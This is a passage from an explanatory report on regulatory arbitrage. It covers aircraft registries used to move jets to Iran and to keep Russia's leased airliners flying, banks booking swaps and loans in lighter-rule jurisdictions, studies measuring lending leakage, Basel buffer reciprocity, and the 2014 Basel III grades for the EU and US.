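The permits expired on 12 April 2025 according to one ch-aviation report and on 17 April according to another. The later date fits a three-month permit that began on 17 January. The earlier date fits the regulator's allegation that somebody altered the certificates to make them valid until 12 July, since the forger would have had to change only the month. On either date, the permits had expired about three months before the jets left for Iran, which was also three days after the altered expiry date.

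On 20 June, Cambodian officials alerted Madagascar to suspicious documents for three of the aircraft, and the regulator then discovered the altered date. All five aircraft still took off from Siem Reap on 15 July. Iranian media reported that two landed at Chabahar, two at Zahedan and one at Mashhad, though ch-aviation could confirm only the arrival at Mashhad. It is still unclear why Cambodia let them go, since it had grounds for suspicion and the right under Article 16 to check their papers before departure. Iran's aviation authority called the purchase legal and said it had used "our unique ways".

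Madagascar's regulator filed a complaint for forgery. If outsiders doctored a certificate that the regulator had issued in good faith, the fault was mostly theirs, but the regulator had still registered five airliners it had not seen, for a company with no record of operating aircraft. Prosecutors suspect that people inside the regulator took part. The president dismissed the transport minister on 29 July 2025, and in August a court sent 22 people to pre-trial detention, among them senior civil aviation officials, according to ch-aviation. The FBI helped with the investigation. One defendant told investigators that the businessman Mamy Ravatomanga, an ally of the president at the time, had received €5 million from the operation. Ravatomanga denies wrongdoing, and his lawyers say that the accounts of the payment contradict each other.

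No court has yet ruled on which version is true. The regulator, now under new management, is the complainant in a case against its own officials. The trial of 38 people opened in late October 2026, but the regulator's lawyers and the prosecution asked for more investigation. Prosecutors alleged that another 13 of the regulator's staff were involved, which could bring the number of defendants to 51, as Mandimbisoa R. reported in *Affaire des Boeing 777* (2026). The anti-corruption court then postponed the trial without setting a new date, according to allAfrica's *Madagascar* (2026). The jets are with Mahan Air, an Iranian airline under American sanctions.

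### Malawi and the earlier A340s

In 2022, four Airbus A340s that had stood for years at Johannesburg airport moved from the register of Guernsey, a British dependency in the Channel Islands, to that of Burkina Faso. They then took off, apparently for Uzbekistan, and ended up in Iran, Iran International reported. As with the 777s, the aircraft moved from an established register to one with less capacity for scrutiny shortly before a delivery flight that did not end at its apparent destination.

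Later reports describe aircraft with Malawian markings or registrations. Middle East Forum's *Malawi Is the New African Gateway for Iranian Aviation Smuggling* describes a Boeing 737 with Malawian markings that reached Iran via Muscat on 23 July 2025, and a second that followed in September. It also describes former Thai Airways A340s stored at Taiyuan in China, three of which received Malawian registrations in mid-2025. Their owner on paper was a new airline with no offices, fleet or staff. Air Data News' *Suspicious Malawi Airline May Be Front for Illegal Airbus Deliveries to Iran* adds that the A340s were briefly registered in Guernsey in early 2024, apparently just for the trip from Thailand to China.

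These claims need more caution than those about Madagascar. The Middle East Forum is an advocacy organisation that wants the United States to sanction the companies involved, and it relies partly on unnamed sources in Iran. Two outlets noticed Malawian markings on the A340s, but markings do not prove that the aircraft were registered in Malawi. Fraudsters had already invented a Malawian ship registry, so forgery is plausible here too.

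The Forum's claim that the network turned to Malawi once Madagascar had closed is also doubtful. The first 737 arrived in Iran eight days after the 777s and six days before Madagascar's minister lost his job. Registering and moving an airliner takes longer than eight days, so if the dates are right, the buyers were preparing the Malawian route while the Malagasy one was still open. Closing a register after a scandal would therefore still have left them a route.

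The threat of a later ban does little to deter a single delivery flight. The lost revenue *R* in the earlier condition for moving is close to zero for a jet that flies to Iran once and stays there, much as it is for a ship on its last voyage to the scrapyard. The useful checks therefore have to come before take-off. The registry can refuse the permit, or the country where the aircraft is parked can keep it on the ground.

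### Russia's leased airliners

Russian airlines registered many of their aircraft in Bermuda for nearly the opposite reason, so that airports around the world would accept them, according to Aviation24.be. Foreign lessors and airports trusted certificates from Bermuda, a British territory in the Atlantic. Under the two governments' Article 83 bis agreement, Russia took over the licensing of crews and Bermuda kept the oversight of airworthiness, FlightGlobal reported. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its airlines had 515 leased aircraft, with Bermuda and Ireland as the main states of registry.

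The European Union responded to the invasion by banning the supply of aircraft, parts, maintenance and insurance to Russia. Lessors demanded their aircraft back. Bermuda had begun to suspend individual airworthiness certificates by 2 March. Its *International Sanctions Press Statement* (Bermuda Civil Aviation Authority, 2022) provisionally suspended all certificates under the agreement with Russia from 23:59 UTC on 12 March. Any aircraft in the air then lost its certificate on landing. The authority said that sanctions had restricted its oversight so much that it could no longer confidently approve the aircraft as airworthy, but it did not allege that they were defective. Ireland also withdrew certificates.

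Russia banned the export of aircraft on 10 March 2022. Four days later it enacted a law that let airlines enter foreign-owned aircraft on the Russian register, and under a decree of 19 March they no longer had to prove that the previous registry had released them. The transport minister, Vitaly Savelyev, told the upper house of parliament that without these aircraft "Russia would remain without aviation". Bermuda and Ireland refused to remove any aircraft unless its owner asked, so the transferred aircraft had two registrations, which Article 18 forbids. Savelyev said in March 2022 that almost 800 aircraft had been transferred, which presumably included aircraft other than the 515 on lease. In September 2023 Ormsbee put the number of leased aircraft on the Russian register at more than 350.

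Ormsbee considers a defence Russia could raise. Under Article 19, a transfer of registration follows national law, so Russia could argue that it had carried out a transfer and that the earlier registrations had lapsed. An American appeals court once accepted a similar argument for a helicopter still on Spain's register, because the Spanish company whose claim blocked its removal from that register no longer existed. But if one country could end another's registration by making its own, any government could take over any aircraft on its territory. Ormsbee rejects the defence for much the same reason.

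ICAO used nearly every procedure it had, as its *Infractions of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2022) records, but this grounded no aircraft. On 18 March it put a list of aircraft with suspended certificates on a secure website and reminded all members of their duty to watch foreign operators. Ten days later it asked Russia to show that other registries had released the aircraft, but received no evidence. On 15 June it issued a "significant safety concern", a formal warning to other members about a country's oversight. The Council found on 22 June that Russia had broken several articles of the convention, including those on registration and airworthiness certificates. It notified all member states in August and took the matter to the ICAO Assembly, and Russia lost its seat on the Council that autumn.

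The effect of Bermuda's decision depended on where an aircraft was flying. China and Turkey refused to admit aircraft with double registrations. Other countries admitted aircraft whose certificates Bermuda had suspended. Russian airlines flew to or from Egypt in early March 2022, Tajikistan and Kyrgyzstan that spring, and Sri Lanka on 6 June, nearly three months after Bermuda had suspended all the certificates, according to ICAO's paper. The suspension had no effect inside Russia, because the convention covers only international flights and the Russian authority was willing to certify the aircraft itself.

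A reputable offshore registry can withdraw a certificate overnight, but the withdrawal takes effect only in states that honour it. Bermuda was not lax for being offshore. It had little connection with the airlines beyond the registration, yet it declined to vouch for their aircraft while the airlines' own government went on certifying them. The episode is an imperfect test of safety enforcement, because sanctions had cut off the oversight in the first place and governments' views of the war may have influenced whom they let in. An ordinary dispute about maintenance might have led more countries to follow the registry, or might have gone unnoticed. Destination states can also go beyond checking individual certificates and bar carriers whose home countries supervise them badly.

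The lessors could not recover most of the aircraft and turned to their insurers. Six actions over about 150 aircraft went to trial together in London, with claims originally worth up to $4.7 billion, according to Browne Jacobson's *Russian aviation dispute*. By then nobody expected the aircraft back soon, and the main question was who had taken them. The lessors' "all risks" insurers would have to pay if the Russian airlines had kept the aircraft for commercial reasons, and their "war risks" insurers would have to pay if the Russian state was responsible.

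The High Court's judgment of 11 June 2025, *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (Butcher, 2025), held that the lessors lost their aircraft because of Russia's export ban of 10 March 2022. The war risks insurers therefore had to pay (City AM, *High Court rules aircraft lenders can recover loss from planes*). AerCap, the world's largest aircraft lessor, was awarded just over $1 billion, about half of the roughly $2 billion it had sought under its all risks cover, according to Claims Journal's *War Risks Insurers Win Bid to Appeal UK Ruling on Jets* (2026).

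On 31 March 2026 the Court of Appeal allowed Chubb, Fidelis and Lloyd's to challenge the ruling, including its finding that there had been a total loss, according to the barristers' chambers 7KBW. In May, Chubb and Fidelis lost a separate attempt to recover around $340 million after paying AerCap, as Corry reported in *Aviation insurers Chubb & Fidelis lose Russian aircraft claims case in London* (2026). Another trial opened in October to decide whether lessors can claim directly on the cover that the Russian airlines had arranged. The reinsurers say Russian law prevents this, according to Law360's *New Russia Aircraft Trial Tests Claims Against Reinsurers*.

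After seizures abroad, returns and purchases, 407 of the 515 aircraft remained, and Russian airlines settled lessors' claims on 204 of them between 2022 and 2025, according to Meduza's *Russia moves to let airlines keep flying foreign-leased planes they never returned* (2026). Airlines probably settled partly so that they could fly the aircraft abroad with less risk of a former owner having them seized. The special regime that lets airlines keep the other 203 without a settlement expires at the end of 2026, and Russia's transport ministry has proposed extending it to the end of 2028.

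## Banks: booking trades and loans where rules are lighter

Unlike a ship or an aircraft, a loan or derivative cannot be physically inspected. The rules that apply to it depend on which entity books it, so a bank can change the responsible supervisor with a new accounting entry or a few altered words in a contract, and the customer may hardly notice.

### One swap, three cities

In a hypothetical trade, a New York bank's salesperson in London sells an interest rate swap to a manufacturer in Milan, and the bank books the contract in its Frankfurt subsidiary. In an interest rate swap, two parties exchange interest payments on an agreed sum but never exchange the sum itself. This swap is for €100 million and runs for ten years. The manufacturer has borrowed at a floating rate and wants certainty, so it pays the bank a fixed 3% (€3 million a year) and receives the floating rate in return.

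The Frankfurt subsidiary owes the manufacturer these payments, so the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, checks that the subsidiary has enough capital and good enough staff to back the swap. British regulators supervise the London office and how its salesperson treats clients, and the Federal Reserve supervises the whole group from the United States. If the bank had booked the swap in London, the ECB would have had no say over the capital backing it, even though the salesperson, client and payments would have been the same.

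The ECB's *Supervisory expectations on booking models* (2018) uses the term "remote booking" for what the salesperson has done, which is to enter a deal directly in the accounts of a different legal entity. The swap also exposes Frankfurt to a rise in interest rates, and the bank's swap traders work in London. So when Frankfurt books the client's swap, it signs a mirror-image swap with the bank's London entity. This is back-to-back booking. In a year when the floating rate is 4%, the payments look like this:

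| Frankfurt's position | Swap with the manufacturer | Mirror swap with London |
|---|---|---|
| Receives | €3 million | €4 million |
| Pays | €4 million | €3 million |
| Net | −€1 million | +€1 million |

The Frankfurt entity breaks even whatever happens to interest rates, and the London entity carries the risk. But Frankfurt now depends on London to pay. If the London entity failed after two years with the floating rate still at 4%, Frankfurt would owe the manufacturer a net €1 million a year for another eight years. It would have no incoming payments to cover this, and might have no traders of its own to arrange a new hedge.

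Banks have ordinary commercial reasons for working this way. If one client wants to pay a fixed rate and another wants to receive one, a bank that holds both swaps in the same entity can offset them. If it holds them in two entities, it has to hedge and find capital for each swap separately. *Future booking*, by the industry body UK Finance, argues that pooling trades in a few entities lets banks offer customers better prices. Back-to-back booking can be used for arbitrage when the entity that signs the contract and the entity that carries the risk face different rules.

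According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Brexit and investment banks*, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority told banks in August 2018 that it was open to back-to-back and remote booking if the banks controlled the conduct risks, while EU authorities wanted more of the work done locally. Britain had less reason to object, since the traders and most of the risk were in London.

### Swaps that lost their guarantees

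In 2010 the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the financial crisis. The act required dealers to report their swaps and to trade the most common ones on electronic platforms open to all buyers and sellers. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the main American regulator of swaps, had to decide how far these rules applied abroad. It had good reason to care about foreign offices. The insurer AIG had needed a $182 billion rescue in 2008 because of trades made by its London office. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had booked $1.2 trillion of swaps to a post office box in the Cayman Islands before it collapsed in 1998.

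The act applied to foreign activities only if they had a "direct and significant" connection with American commerce. In July 2013, the CFTC issued guidance that applied most of the rules to a foreign affiliate if its American parent guaranteed its swaps. Almost all of these swaps carried such a guarantee at the time. Clients expected the parent in New York to promise to pay if the affiliate in London could not. Gary Gensler, the CFTC's chair, thought the test would cover virtually all the swaps that American banks traded around the world.

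*U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation*, Levinson's (2015) investigation for Reuters, describes how the banks removed guarantees from their contracts. They had lobbied hard over the guidance, and the five largest met the CFTC more than 300 times between 2010 and 2013. A footnote in the final draft said that only "explicit" promises of support counted as guarantees, so the banks concluded that they could escape the rules by deleting the word "guarantee" and its equivalents. A former bank official recalled that the banks' lawyer, Edward Rosen, had raised the idea on a call in 2012. Rosen said it came up only after the CFTC had issued the guidance.

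The banks then asked clients to sign amended contracts. Michael Beaton, a derivatives lawyer, estimated that the five largest banks had changed "hundreds of thousands" of contracts by mid-2014. Goldman Sachs had started earlier, asking clients in March 2012 for standing permission to move their swaps between its affiliates. A client that agreed could make a deal with the New York affiliate in the morning and have a contract with the London or Singapore affiliate by the afternoon. Bank of America told clients that from 25 November 2014 it would book all euro and sterling swaps in its London affiliate, though a spokesman said the bank did not force anyone to move.

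American banks' recorded monthly volume in the market where dealers trade euro interest rate swaps with each other fell nearly 90%, from more than $1 trillion in January 2013 to $125 billion in August 2014. By December 2014, certain American swaps markets had lost 95% of their trading volume. The banks were trading as much as before, but the data now counted their London affiliates as European banks. The shift was largest in these markets. Swaps and other derivatives with a face value of $220 trillion remained on the books in the United States, and the five largest banks held 92% of them.

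The banks said they were following their customers. ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, replied to Reuters in *Summer Reading* (2015) that any swap with an American counterparty still had to comply with Dodd-Frank, wherever the bank booked it. The dispute was about swaps with foreign clients, who had their own rules to follow and did not want a second set. Bank executives added that European trading venues had begun to turn American banks away to stay outside the CFTC's reach. This fairly explains why a German insurer would prefer an American bank's unguaranteed London affiliate. It also shows that a large domestic market gives a home regulator little protection when the customers are abroad and can go to a French or British bank instead. Timing mattered too, because the EU did not require platform trading for its most common swaps until January 2018.

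The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, a Wall Street lobby group, argued in 2014 talking points for its members that removing parent banks' guarantees of their affiliates made losses less likely to spread to the United States. On paper that is right, because the parent may now let the affiliate fail. But Simon Johnson, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, thought there was almost always a link back to the main bank at home in a crisis.

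Prices are some evidence for Johnson's view. Investors who received the new contracts said that prices hardly changed, even though clients who lose a guarantee from one of the world's largest banks ought to demand better terms, as one hedge fund's lawyer told Reuters. The investors may have expected New York to rescue the affiliate with or without a written promise. They may also have had little choice. JP Morgan told one hedge fund to sign or find another bank, and the fund signed.

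The Federal Reserve still supervised the banks' worldwide operations, and their affiliates still had to report swaps to a central database. The banks mainly escaped the rules on how to trade swaps and, at first, on how much collateral to collect.

The CFTC wrote to the five banks to ask about the practice, according to American Banker's *Bank Moves to Avoid Overseas Swap Rules Watched by Treasury*. In May 2016 it issued a rule on collateral for swaps that do not go through a clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller and guarantees payment. The rule applied to a foreign dealer if an American parent included the dealer in its consolidated accounts, even without a guarantee. Consolidation depends on ownership and control, so a bank cannot remove it by editing a contract. In many cases the dealer could still comply by following foreign collateral rules that the CFTC judged comparable.

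In October 2016 the CFTC proposed using the same test to decide which foreign affiliates had to register as swap dealers. The proposal also dealt with swaps that staff in the United States arranged and the bank then assigned to a foreign affiliate. The CFTC had not voted on a final rule when the Trump administration took office, and the proposal lapsed. In a paper covered by Bloomberg's *Swap Loophole Leaves U.S. Taxpayers on Hook for Trades* (2018), the law professor Michael Greenberger argued that four banks with about 90% of American swaps trading could still shift contracts to foreign subsidiaries.

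In July 2020 the CFTC voted three to two to replace much of the 2013 guidance with a binding rule. The rule kept the guarantee as its main test and defined it narrowly. It added a category for large foreign subsidiaries that have no guarantee but could still endanger an American parent. This category excluded subsidiaries that the Federal Reserve already supervised as part of an American bank holding company, which left out most of the affiliates that had caused the trouble. The majority relied on the Federal Reserve to watch for danger to the parent. This reasonably answers the worry about bailouts, but the Federal Reserve does not enforce the CFTC's rules on how dealers trade. Apart from the collateral rule, the banks largely kept what they had gained in 2013.

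### Trading desks that moved from London

The CFTC had seen contracts leave the United States and feared that the risk was still in New York. The ECB faced the opposite problem after Brexit, when contracts moved to the euro area but banks sent the risk back to London.

While the United Kingdom was in the single market, a bank in London could serve clients across the EU under its British licence, an arrangement known as passporting. It lost that right on 1 January 2021. Several international banks moved their business with EU clients to subsidiaries in the euro area. The ECB told journalists that the largest banks among them had moved about €1.6 trillion of assets by the end of 2022, compared with €1.2 trillion in the plans it had agreed with them in 2018, according to Oman Observer's *ECB gives banks final post-Brexit orders*.

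A bank can book assets in one country while making the decisions about them in another. In 2018 the ECB warned banks against setting up "empty shells", entities that sign contracts in the EU but depend on people and systems elsewhere. It expected banks to book EU products and transactions with EU clients in the EU, and to keep the people managing the risk there. A subsidiary also had to be able to hedge with outside firms, so it could survive if the rest of its group failed.

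In spring 2020 the ECB began to check this desk by desk. A trading desk is a team that buys and sells one type of product, such as government bonds. *The desks mapping review* (Enria 2022), a post by the chair of the ECB's supervisory board, reports that the review covered 264 desks at seven banks. About 70% of the desks used back-to-back booking. About 20% were split desks, where the main desk stays abroad and a second team in the euro area manages the risk that arises there. The ECB had already examined an eighth bank. Global Trading's *ECB orders banks to bolster empty shell trading desks* names the eight as JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, HSBC, Barclays and UBS.

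Enria worried most that, as in the Milan example, the parent would fail and leave the local entity with large unhedged positions. Supervisors in different countries might then each try to keep money within their own borders. Enria also thought that in normal times distant risk managers made it harder to see what was going on, and that sending revenue abroad gave local managers poor incentives.

The ECB ranked the desks by risk, trading income, volume and number of trades, and picked out 56 as important enough to need action. These made up about a fifth of the desks but between 40% and 46% of the risk-weighted assets, depending on which of the ECB's accounts one uses. The ECB did not tell banks to stop back-to-back booking, but it planned binding decisions that could require each of the 56 desks to have a head in the euro area, with pay tied to the local entity's results, and enough senior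 traders there to manage the risk. The decisions could also limit hedging within the group. Enria accepted that some foreign exchange risk was better managed centrally.

By November 2023 the plan had become more specific. In *Post-Brexit stocktake and the way forward* (2023), the ECB expected banks to run 14 of the 56 desks entirely from within the EU and the other 42 with much stronger local teams. The number of traders would rise by 132, to 306, an increase of about three-quarters but not a large move out of London. The banks proposed to put substantial trading teams for European government bonds and euro swaps in the euro area, and to use split desks for most shares.

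A second measure made back-to-back booking less convenient. Banking rules limit how much any one counterparty may owe a bank, and a subsidiary that passes all its risk to London soon has a very large claim on London. Claims within a group can be exempt from this limit. A&O Shearman's *ECB's revision of its options and discretions* (2022) describes a policy change under which banks could no longer judge for themselves whether they qualified for the exemption when the group company was outside the EU, and the ECB had to assess them first.

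The ECB had meant to issue its binding decisions by the end of 2022, but in November 2023 it was still collecting the banks' comments on the drafts. Banks would have up to 18 months to comply after the final decisions, so the last deadlines could not fall before the middle of 2025, about seven years after the ECB first set out what it wanted. Supervisors generally keep decisions about individual banks confidential, and there is little public evidence of how fully these banks have complied. The ECB did say in 2023 that some of them had begun to treat the EU as a business to build up rather than a regulatory chore, and were increasingly hiring locally instead of arguing about who should leave London.

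EU regulators have since turned to branches. Unlike a subsidiary, a branch is legally part of the foreign bank. On 9 January 2026 the European Banking Authority published draft standards on how branches of non-EU banks must keep their books, and sent them to the European Commission. A branch must record the assets and liabilities that it books or originates, according to Mondo Visione's *The EBA Publishes Final Draft Technical Standards On Booking Arrangements* (2026). Because the rule covers loans that a branch originates, the French supervisor should be able to see a loan that a Paris branch arranges and its head office books in New York, although the record doesn't by itself give the supervisor any power over the loan.

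The ECB had more bargaining power than the CFTC. A bank that wants to sell swaps throughout the EU needs a subsidiary there, and the ECB can set conditions for running it. The CFTC was trying to regulate London affiliates that served foreign clients, who did not need an American bank.

### How much lending moves

Trading volumes show that banks can relabel contracts on a large scale, but they don't measure how much this undermines a rule's purpose. Economists have measured that effect more directly for loans.

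The best-known estimate, from Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek's *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (2014), relies on the separate capital requirements that the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the British bank supervisor, set for each bank between 1998 and 2007. Most countries applied the Basel minimum of 8% to every bank. The British requirements averaged 10.8% and reached 23%, and the FSA changed them 132 times during the period.

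The FSA set capital requirements for 48 British-owned banks and 56 subsidiaries of foreign banks, while supervisors in the banks' home countries set them for 173 foreign branches in the United Kingdom. A British company could therefore borrow from two banks in London that were subject to different capital requirements.

Aiyar and colleagues first estimated what a higher requirement did to lending by the banks that had to meet it. In simplified form, the equation was

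Δ*L* = *a* + *b*₀Δ*K*₀ + *b*₁Δ*K*₁ + *b*₂Δ*K*₂ + *b*₃Δ*K*₃ + demand + other controls

where Δ*L* is the growth in a bank's lending during a quarter, *a* is a constant for that bank, and Δ*K*₀ to Δ*K*₃ are the changes in its capital requirement in that quarter and the three before it. The sum of the four *b* terms gives the total effect. When the requirement rose by one percentage point, lending growth fell by between 5.7 and 8 percentage points in total.

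A bank might also lend less because its customers want fewer loans. To allow for this, the study tracked employment in 14 sectors and weighted each sector by its share of the bank's loans. The FSA might also have raised requirements at banks whose loans were already going bad, and which would have cut their lending anyway. The evidence is against this, because the FSA concentrated on banks' organisation and systems rather than their loan books (an official review criticised it for that after the crisis), and changes in loan losses did not predict changes in requirements.

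The study also found that the foreign branches lent more when competing banks faced higher requirements, which offset about a third of the fall in the regulated banks' lending. No bank had to relocate, because the branches were already in London and took business from competitors whose requirements had gone up.

The one-third figure covers only loans to businesses outside finance. The study left out household lending, where 15 banks made over 99% of the loans and foreign branches could hardly have filled the gap as easily. But it also left out companies that borrowed directly from banks abroad or issued bonds, so total leakage for large companies may have been higher. The period studied did not include a recession, when foreign banks might have been less eager to lend.

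Reinhardt and Sowerbutts similarly found, across many countries, that foreign banks lent more to a country when it tightened capital requirements. Houston, Lin and Ma used a broader measure, the yearly growth in bank claims from 26 mostly rich countries on 120 others between 1996 and 2007, and compared it with surveys of each country's banking rules. They found that claims grew faster when the bank's home country had strict capital rules and tight limits on what banks could do, and more slowly when the receiving country did. In separate data on 301 large banks, those from countries with strict rules were also more likely to have a branch or subsidiary in countries with lighter rules.

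However, the data have an important gap because they don't show which office booked each loan. They classify each claim by the bank's nationality, so a loan from an American bank's London office to a British bank counts as an American claim on Britain. If a bank made the loan from its head office under strict home rules, it avoided very little regulation.

Demirgüç-Kunt, Horváth and Huizinga (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Loan Location Decisions by Multinational Banks*, filled this gap with data on syndicated loans, which several banks make together to one borrower. Their sample contained 214,230 contributions to such loans by 42 banking groups between 1999 and 2014. For each contribution they listed all the countries where the group could have booked it and asked what predicted the choice. The probability of choosing country *c* was

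*P*(*c*) = exp(*βX*(*c*)) / Σ exp(*βX*(*j*))

where *X* stands for the characteristics of a country, including the strictness of its capital rules, *β* for the weight on each characteristic, and the sum runs over every country *j* open to the group. Because the comparison is between locations for the same loan, differences between borrowers or between banks cannot explain the result.

Stricter capital rules made banks less likely to book a loan in a country. An increase of one standard deviation in strictness cut the odds by 20.7%. The average location had an 18.2% chance of being chosen, so its chance would fall to about 15%. The effect was moderate overall, but larger for weakly capitalised banks, which have the most to gain, and for borrowers that outsiders could easily assess. When a banking group had an office in the borrower's country, strict rules there made almost no difference to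 whether it used that office, presumably because the local staff knew the borrower.

Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues found arbitrage between 1999 and 2006 but none between 2007 and 2014. They attribute the change to the extra capital banks held after the crisis, since a bank comfortably above the minimum gains little by booking loans where the minimum is looser. The British study and Houston and colleagues both use data that end in 2007, so their estimates cover the years when banks had the strongest incentive to do this. Those estimates are probably a poor guide to well-capitalised banks today, although the incentive could return if banks let their capital fall.

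Foreign subsidiaries provided only 7% to 16% of cross-border syndicated lending from 1995 to 2016, a smaller share than the attention to booking might suggest. Sometimes the bank's home country has the lighter rules. Temesvary (2015), in *The Role of Regulatory Arbitrage in U.S. Banks' International Lending Flows*, found that American banks lent less through their local affiliates and more directly from the United States where foreign regulators were powerful and independent.

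Banks can also enter a country with lighter rules by buying a bank there. Karolyi and Taboada (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, studied 916 cross-border deals between 1995 and 2012 and found that buyers tended to come from countries with stronger regulation than their targets. Karolyi concluded that some forms of arbitrage may be no cause for concern. That is plausible here, since a well-supervised buyer may run a weak bank better than its old owners did. But the buyer could also use the new subsidiary to take risks that its home supervisor would not allow, and the direction of the deals alone does not show which happens more often.

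### Charging the borrower's rate

The Basel Committee had to deal with leakage when it designed the countercyclical capital buffer, part of Basel III. National authorities raise the buffer when lending is growing dangerously fast and lower it in a downturn. The rate is normally between 0% and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, on top of the ordinary capital requirement. A bank that falls short faces limits on dividends and other payouts.

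If a capital buffer applied only to domestic banks, foreign banks would replace some of the lending it restrained, as they did under the British requirements. Paul Tucker, then deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in 2011 that the buffer would be less effective if foreign lenders were "completely free to step into the gap".

The Committee's solution was reciprocity. Each supervisor applies to its own banks the buffer rate of the country where the borrower is. If Sweden, say, sets a rate of 2%, the German supervisor must make German banks hold an extra 2% against their loans to Swedish companies. A bank's overall buffer rate is then an average of the national rates, weighted by where its loans to households and businesses are:

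*buffer rate* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *wₙrₙ*

where *r* is the rate in each country and *w* is that country's share of the bank's lending, measured by the capital it requires. Suppose a German bank has risk-weighted loans of €60 billion to borrowers in a country with a 2% rate and €40 billion to borrowers in a country with a rate of zero. Its overall rate is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 0% = 1.2%. On €100 billion of loans it must hold another €1.2 billion, which is exactly 2% of the €60 billion.

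Reciprocity ties a capital requirement to the borrower, when it would normally be tied to the bank, so the bank gains nothing by moving the loan to another office. The same 2% applies whether it lends from Frankfurt, from a branch in the borrower's country or from a subsidiary in a third country, as long as the supervisors concerned take part. The bank could avoid the charge by lending to somebody else, which is what the authority intended when it raised the rate.

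Reciprocity works only where supervisors can tell where the borrower is. A Swedish company might borrow through a finance company in Luxembourg, so under the Basel rules, banks should assign the loan to the country where the ultimate risk lies when they can. Reciprocity is compulsory only up to 2.5%, and a country that wants a higher rate has to ask others to match the excess.

The buffer also covers only part of bank regulation. It excludes the requirements that a supervisor sets for an individual bank, which were the kind that leaked in Britain, and it does not apply to investment funds and other non-bank lenders. Agreements between supervisors can themselves redirect lending. Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, cited by Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues, found that when supervisors agreed to cooperate over a bank, the bank tended to shift lending and risk to subsidiaries in countries outside the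 agreement.

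## Basel III diluted: how the EU and the US departed from the agreed text

A bank doesn't need to book a loan abroad if its own government has lowered the capital charge. Governments have plenty of room to do this because the central bankers and supervisors who negotiate the Basel standards mostly don't write the laws that implement them. In the EU, the European Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the member governments amend it. In the United States, the banking agencies write the detailed rules, but they have to stay within the statutes Congress has passed.

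### How members grade each other

The Basel Committee's grading programme, the RCAP, dates from 2012. Its current handbook, *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2025), sets out a process that takes about a year. The country first assesses itself. A team of experts from other members then checks its rules line by line and lists every place where they are weaker than the standard. The team estimates how each deviation affects the capital ratios of a sample of banks, or uses its own judgement where it lacks good data.

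The team grades each component of the rules, such as market risk, and then the framework as a whole. In 2014 the four grades were compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant and non-compliant. The Committee has since given the third grade a milder name, "partially non-compliant", and says it did so for clarity.

A country gets no credit for rules stricter than Basel's, and its overall grade should normally be no more than one step above its lowest component grade. A separate team reviews the draft. The Committee then approves the report by consensus, without the assessed member taking part, and publishes it with that member's reply. The handbook provides for no penalties. The assessors don't examine how well supervisors apply the rules, so a country with lax enforcement could still earn the top grade.

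### The December 2014 grades

The Basel Committee published its assessments of the EU and the United States on 5 December 2014. The EU results appear in *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014), and the US results in *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2014).

| Grade | EU (14 components) | United States (13 components) |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 8 | 7 |
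| Largely compliant | 4 | 4 |
| Materially non-compliant | 1: banks' own models for credit risk | 2: securitisation, standardised market risk |
| Non-compliant | 1: counterparty credit risk | 0 |
| Overall | Materially non-compliant | Largely compliant |

By then the Committee had assessed seven other members and found them all compliant, which explains the title of *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* (2014), published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel. Rivalry between the EU and the US probably doesn't explain the grades. Five of the seven experts on the American assessment came from the European Commission or European national authorities, and they still gave the United States the better result.

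The Basel standard set capital requirements for securitisations, which bundle loans into securities, partly by their credit ratings. In the Dodd-Frank Act, however, Congress barred US banking rules from referring to ratings, so the American agencies substituted a formula. They argued that it required more capital on average than the Basel method. The assessors replied that it produced materially lower risk-weighted assets at some large banks.

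On market risk, the United States had made permanent a Basel concession that was meant to be temporary. The concession covered securitisations that banks hold for trading, and it materially affected the capital ratios of a few large banks. The US agencies said they had kept it because the Basel Committee was late in finishing its review of the trading rules.

Other American deviations were smaller. For example, the rules on insurance subsidiaries were looser than Basel's, but the net assets of those subsidiaries came to less than 0.3% of their parents' risk-weighted assets. The assessors noted that this would change if a big American bank bought a large insurer.

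### The derivatives exemption

The EU's lowest grade came from an exemption for certain derivatives. A bank that is owed money on a swap can take a loss even if nobody defaults. Suppose interest rates have moved so that the Milan manufacturer in the earlier example owes its bank an expected €5 million over the rest of the swap. If the market's expected loss on the company's debts then rises from 1% to 4%, the swap's value to the bank falls by €150,000, from €4.95 million to €4.8 million.

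Accountants call the deduction from the swap's value a credit valuation adjustment (CVA). Banks lost heavily on such adjustments during the financial crisis, so Basel III made them hold capital against future losses of this kind. The EU exempted trades with most non-financial companies, pension funds and governments. Legislators feared that banks would pass the cost on and that companies would stop hedging against changes in interest rates and exchange rates. They thought this mattered more in Europe, where companies depend more on banks for finance.

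The European Banking Authority (EBA) was not persuaded. After collecting data from 32 banks, the EBA (2015) concluded that the exempted risk "can be substantial and should be captured prudentially", and attributed the EU's poor overall grade largely to this exemption. Its estimates show how much was at stake:

- Ending the exemptions would raise banks' capital requirements for counterparty risk by over 150%, and one unnamed bank's capital ratio would fall by three percentage points, according to *CVA switchback will hit bank capital ratios, EBA says*. A bank reporting a ratio of 12%, say, would have to report 9%.
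- For the median bank, the CVA charge would be 2.77 times as large, or almost four times if trades within the banking group also counted, although the EBA's *2015 CVA Risk Monitoring Exercise* warned about the quality of the data.
- Keeping the exemption for corporate derivatives alone would save EU banks €18.2 billion under the final version of Basel III, according to *CVA exemption in Basel III could save EU banks more than €18bn*.

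Other members had also softened the Basel charge, though less than the EU had, and the EBA saw faults in the charge itself. The EBA therefore recommended that the EU reconsider all the exemptions, and possibly remove them, once the Committee had revised the charge. The Committee published its revision in July 2020, but the EU kept the exemptions.

### The discount on loans to small firms

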